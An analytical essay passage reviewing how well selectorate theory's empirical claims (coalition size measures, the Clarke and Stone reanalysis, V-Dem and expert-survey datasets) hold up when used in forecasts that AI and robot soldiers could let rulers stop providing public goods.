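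The amount of public goods a ruler provides also depends on where her money comes from. With the 2008 functions, she still provides about 156 units as W approaches zero, because that amount leaves her the most tax revenue after paying for them. The figure falls to zero only when income from AI replaces the tax. These figures cover only the goods she would provide to stay in power or raise money, and she might provide some for other reasons.

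If the ruler needs no supporters, her whole budget is surplus, and she could spend it on palaces, a war, a religion or hospitals. In the toy example, a ruler who spent a tenth of her revenue on the public would provide 100 units of public goods. A ruler who needed ten supporters and provided only what their loyalty required would provide 10.

Whether a ruler would keep the hospitals open depends on her character and beliefs, which selectorate theory leaves out. Foreign governments might still restrain her, and her machines might stop obeying her. But if neither happened, the public would have no way to make her keep the hospitals open after she changed her mind.

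## How well the borrowed claims have been tested

A result can be true in a model and still tell us little about real governments. A writer who uses selectorate theory in a forecast about AI therefore needs evidence that rulers with few supporters have treated the public worse, and that the small number of supporters was the reason. Political scientists have looked for such evidence for more than twenty years, and their work is difficult mainly because nobody can count the members of a winning coalition.

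### Turning countries into numbers

*The Logic of Political Survival* estimated the size of the winning coalition (W) by giving each country up to four points a year. A country got one point if its government wasn't wholly or partly military, and another if its chief executive hadn't inherited the job or taken it in a rigged, unopposed election. It got a third point if the job was open to people outside a ruling family, and a fourth if lasting political groups regularly competed for national influence. Dividing the total by four gives five possible scores, from 0 to 1. The selectorate (S) scored 0 if the country had no legislature, 0.5 if it had an unelected one and 1 if it had an elected one.

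These scores rank countries roughly but don't measure how many supporters a leader needs. A junta of five officers and a junta of fifty would get the same score. The book describes the measures as "crude and primitive" but good enough to show whether politics broadly follows the model.

The results looked impressive. Moving from the smallest coalition to the largest was associated with 13.5 more years of life expectancy and a 20 to 40 percent reduction in illiteracy. Countries with large coalitions also had faster growth and more civil liberties, and their leaders lost office sooner.

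The loyalty norm (W/S) was tested much less thoroughly. S has only three possible scores, and W/S has a correlation of 0.99 with W in these data. The 2003 tests therefore can't show whether leaders gain from having many possible replacements for their supporters, as the model predicts.

### Coalition size or democracy?

Most of the ratings behind W came from Polity, a dataset that scores countries on how democratic they are. W and democracy have a correlation of about 0.8, so people in countries with large coalitions might live longer because of something else about democracy, such as a free press. To separate the two, a researcher has to compare countries that are equally democratic but have coalitions of different sizes.

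The 2003 book tried to separate the effect of W from that of democracy with an unusual method. It first used W and S to predict each country's democracy score, then controlled only for the part of the score that they couldn't predict. Because that part is uncorrelated with W, the calculation attributed to W everything that W and democracy had in common.

Clarke and Stone proved that controlling only for the part of democracy that W does not explain gives the same estimate for W as leaving democracy out. In their simplest demonstration, the estimated effect of W on government spending was 7.76 with no controls and still 7.76 when they added that part of democracy.

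They then redid 70 of the book's estimates with the actual scores. In 28 cases, the effect was no longer statistically significant, and in 5 more it was significant but in the opposite direction. The original technique had exaggerated the effect in 64 of the 70. The book's estimate of the gain in life expectancy was more than four times too large, and the corrected gain is about three years. The book also estimated that government spending was 2.3 percentage points of GDP higher with the largest coalition than with the smallest, but after the correction, spending was 4.5 points lower with the largest coalition.

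The book had treated national income in the same way, and this sometimes affected its results more than its treatment of democracy did. It estimated the effect of W on savings at 12.6. Clarke and Stone show that using the leftover version of income had added about 23 to that figure and using the leftover version of democracy had subtracted about 8, so the corrected effect was −2.6. Most of the apparent effect of large coalitions on savings arose because countries with large coalitions tend to be rich.

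Clarke and Stone also tried a different measure of W/S, from Bingham Powell's work on elections. Of the 29 results, 2 supported the theory, 10 contradicted it and 17 were inconclusive.

The book's four authors replied with *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008) in the same issue of the *American Political Science Review*. They accepted the criticism of their technique but not the conclusion. In new tests, they controlled for the elements of democracy that their measure of W doesn't include. W had the predicted effect on 28 of 31 public and private goods, and for 25 of the 31 it explained more of the variation than the other elements of democracy did.

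Neither design fully separates W from democracy. Polity's democracy score and the 2003 measure of W share three ingredients, so when Clarke and Stone hold democracy constant, they also hold much of W constant, which could hide a real effect of W. The reply avoids this problem, but its estimate of W's effect can include anything that competitive elections achieve in other ways, such as exposing incompetent officials. Still, the enormous effects in the 2003 book are clearly too unreliable to quote in an argument about AI.

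The dispute weakens AI-risk writers' claim that public goods will disappear *because* the coalition shrinks. This hardly matters if they are predicting a coup. A president who seizes power usually cancels elections, closes newspapers and comes to depend on fewer people, and the public can expect to suffer whichever change is responsible. The weakness matters much more if they expect elections and newspapers to continue while AI reduces the number of people a leader needs. The historical data contain little evidence about that combination.

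### Better measures of the coalition

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *A new indicator of coalition size*, replaced the old measure of W with one based on expert surveys by V-Dem, a large project that rates countries' political institutions. They used the same four-part measure in their study of coups and revolutions. They express each part as a distance from the world average, average the four, and rescale the result so that the lowest score in the data is 0 and the highest is 1. The new W has thousands of possible values instead of five.

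A new measure of coalition size generally accounted for 30 measures of government policy better than eight common indicators of regime type did, both across all countries and among democracies and nondemocracies separately. The result for nondemocracies is the most useful for the AI argument, because it suggests that knowing the size of a dictatorship's coalition tells us more about its policies than knowing only that it is a dictatorship.

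But a better fit doesn't prove that coalition size causes the policies. Independent election monitors and opposition parties are also a large part of what people mean by democracy, so it is still hard to separate the effect of coalition size from that of democracy. In their study of coups and revolutions, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith got similar results when they used Polity's democracy score in place of W. This makes their findings about institutional change more reliable, but we can't tell from them whether W or democracy matters.

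In *Behind the Throne*, Knutsen, Dahlum and colleagues (2025) tried to measure supporters more directly. They asked roughly 1,000 experts which groups each government since 1789 had relied on. A group counted only if it supported the regime and could endanger it by withdrawing that support. The experts also estimated the total size of these groups on a five-step scale, from about 1 percent of the population or less to more than 30 percent. A statistical model turned their answers into a continuous score.

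| Measure | What it uses | Possible values | Whose supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 2003 book | Military rule, access to the top job, political competition | Five | The leader's |
| Bueno de Mesquita and Smith | Election monitors, opposition parties, barriers to parties, closed succession | Thousands | The leader's |
| Knutsen and colleagues | Experts' estimates of size | Five steps, turned into a continuous score | The regime's |

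Knutsen and colleagues found that institutions poorly predict the size of an autocrat's coalition. Egypt under Gamal Abdel Nasser was a military regime, which lowers a country's score in the 2003 measure. Yet its support coalition scored about 1.3, close to the average of 1.4 for democracies. Some nineteenth-century military regimes in Bolivia scored below −2. Studies that estimate coalition size from institutions therefore contain a good deal of error.

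Popularity is also a poor guide to whether a ruler has stopped needing people, so AI-risk writers can't find this out from opinion polls. Another dataset put support for Juvénal Habyarimana's government at 62 percent of Rwandans in 1980, but the government's support coalition scored well below the world median because the regime depended on party bosses and army officers.

The same data help test the claim that robot soldiers would free rulers from their coalitions. Among autocracies since 1789, the experts named the military as the most important support group more often than any other, but only in 19 percent of cases, followed by the aristocracy (17 percent) and foreign governments or colonial powers (14 percent). Many of these other groups had their own soldiers or could influence the army, so the figures probably understate the effect of automating the army. But an autocrat who replaced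 her army would often still depend on another group.

Kiflemariam and Knutsen (2026) report in *Coalitions of Regime Supporters and Regime Survival* that regimes with larger and more varied coalitions last longer. An otherwise average regime backed by one social group has about a 10 percent chance of collapsing in a given year, compared with less than 4 percent for a regime backed by ten or more. If the risk stayed constant, the first would last about 10 years on average and the second more than 25.

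A regime can outlast its leaders, so this need not contradict the prediction that leaders with small coalitions stay in power longer. Mexico's regime under its long-ruling party, the PRI, had a broad coalition and survived for decades, while each president served a single six-year term.

The finding counts against the idea that a narrow dictatorship is naturally secure, which matters for Forethought's warning about rulers who might never lose power. However, larger coalitions seem to protect regimes from popular uprisings but not from coups. Loyal machines could put down uprisings, so a ruler who had them would have less reason to keep a broad coalition.

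### When nobody knows who the supporters are

Measuring W is hardest where no working rule governs how a leader can lose office. Gallagher and Hanson (2013) examined the theory in *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory*, part of a book on why communist rule survived in countries such as China and Cuba. They developed their critique in *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, concluding that the theory is a blunt instrument for understanding autocracies.

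In China in the 1980s, the Communist Party's Central Committee formally chose the party's general secretary, but Deng Xiaoping and a few other elderly leaders, some of them officially retired, forced out two general secretaries in three years. The winning coalition could have been a majority of the Central Committee or fewer than ten men, and we can't tell which from the party's rules.

Gallagher and Hanson also argue that errors in measuring W and S cast doubt on the 2003 book's central findings about how long rulers survive. Clarke and Stone had reanalyzed only the chapters on economic policy and public goods, so their criticism did not cover these findings.

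Their remaining objection is that the theory's assumptions are too restrictive, which made the idea of a selectorate less useful than it had been in earlier work on autocracies. In Susan Shirk's 1993 study of China, for example, party leaders appointed many of the officials who helped choose them, so each side had power over the other. The 2003 model can't represent this, because its supporters are interchangeable and the leader doesn't choose who belongs to the selectorate.

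This makes it harder to claim that AI will reduce the number of people a ruler must satisfy. If experts can't agree whether an autocrat needs eight people or two hundred, they will also struggle to tell whether a new surveillance system has lowered the number.

*Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance* (Hanson and Gallagher, 2012) examines the developmental states of East Asia, another difficult set of cases for a theory in which small coalitions lead to neglect. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships until the late 1980s, but they grew very fast and educated nearly all their children.

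These two cases are less of a problem for AI-risk writers, and may even help them. Both governments needed skilled workers for their export industries and soldiers to face a hostile neighbor. If that is why they built schools, the cases fit Drago and Laine's account of why states invest in people better than they fit selectorate theory. A similar dictator with labor-replacing AI and robot soldiers would have much less reason to build schools.

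### Supporters with power of their own

In the model, a supporter stays loyal because she will probably lose her private goods if the leader falls. The political scientist Jessica Weeks rejects this assumption in *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She argues that members of a small ruling group usually have their own sources of power and often owe their position to seniority or competence rather than the leader's favor, so they can expect to remain important under someone else. She also objects that the theory assumes all leaders see the world the same way, although different kinds of regime may bring different kinds of people to power.

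In the toy example, a leader with ten supporters and a selectorate of 1,000 pays each supporter about 50 and keeps 493, because a defector has only a 1 percent chance of a lasting place under the challenger. If that chance were 90 percent, the leader would have to pay each supporter 90 and would keep only 90. Zeilberger gets a similar result by making places under the existing leader less secure. In both cases, a small coalition becomes much less profitable for the leader.

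Weeks's objection weakens the claim that a ruler who needs only a few people can do as she likes. Those few may be able to restrain her, even if they do nothing for the public. But AI might take away the power of the people Weeks describes. Once machines that obey only the ruler replace a general's troops, he has nothing to offer a challenger and is as replaceable as the model assumes. The head of the company that maintains the machines would be in a much stronger position, since every possible ruler would need her.

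### The trouble with anecdotes

*The Dictator's Handbook* relies mostly on stories. Turchin, who uses mathematical models to study history, argues in a blog post that Bueno de Mesquita and Smith picked only examples that suited them. One of the book's examples, Robert Rizzo of Bell, was the highest-paid city manager in the United States, so readers can learn very little from his case about what ordinary city managers do.

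Turchin also found errors in the book. It has "Kerensky's revolutionaries" storming the Winter Palace in February 1917, but the Bolsheviks did that in October. It attributes the army's refusal to stop the protests of 1917 to the tsar's ban on vodka, which cut his tax revenue until he could no longer buy loyalty. Turchin thinks this has nothing to do with the real causes of the revolution.

The dispute about the army affects how dangerous it would be to replace soldiers with robots. If soldiers refuse to fire on a crowd mainly because nobody has paid them, a ruler with enough money can buy their obedience without robots. If they refuse for other reasons, such as sympathy with the crowd, human soldiers are a check on rulers that the theory mostly leaves out, and replacing them would be more dangerous than it predicts.

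Turchin's larger complaint is that some leaders are selfish and others aren't, and that some generations of politicians behave better than others. This is a problem for the claim that powerful people never help others out of kindness. A reader of the post replied that the book admits well-meaning leaders exist, and argues only that those who help the public at their supporters' expense tend to lose power.

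That is a good defense of the theory as long as someone can replace the leader. If nobody can, no rival will punish her for being generous, and Turchin's point about character matters most.

### Beyond the range of the data

Every government in these datasets, including those of oil states, depended on people to do its work and enforce its orders. Historical tests therefore cannot directly show what rulers would do if machines took over both labor and coercion.

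The measures also don't distinguish between very small values of W. In the newer measure, a score of 0 means the lowest score on record, not a ruler without supporters. The smallest category on the scale that Knutsen and colleagues gave their experts is about 1 percent of the population or less. In a country of 50 million, that includes both a ruler who needs 500,000 people and one who needs five. Many forecasts of the worst AI outcomes are about falls in W within that range.

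Research on digital surveillance comes somewhat closer to testing the borrowed claims. Xu Xu, in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), compared Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. Surveillance led local governments to spend more on public security, arrest more activists, and provide fewer public goods. Martin Beraja and colleagues found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that unrest led Chinese local governments to buy more facial-recognition technology, which reduced later unrest. These results support the claim that rulers who can control people more easily will do less to please them. But human police still made the arrests, and neither study shows that the winning coalition shrank.

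The 2026 formal model by Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita can represent easier repression, but members of the leader's coalition still decide whether to repress.

Past data could understate how much a smaller coalition would reduce public goods if AI income replaced taxes. Rulers with small coalitions have often had other reasons to provide public goods, because they needed healthy workers and feared revolt. If real countries resembled the earlier example where the first public goods bring in the most tax, a researcher would conclude from past data that shrinking the coalition from 500 to ten cuts public goods by less than two-thirds. Once AI income had replaced the taxes, the same change would cut them by 98 percent.

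The data could also mislead in the other direction. The bad record of small-coalition governments comes largely from poor countries, where spending more on the public left a ruler noticeably less for her supporters. If AI made a government enormously rich, decent public services might take up so small a share of its budget that even a mildly generous ruler would pay for them.
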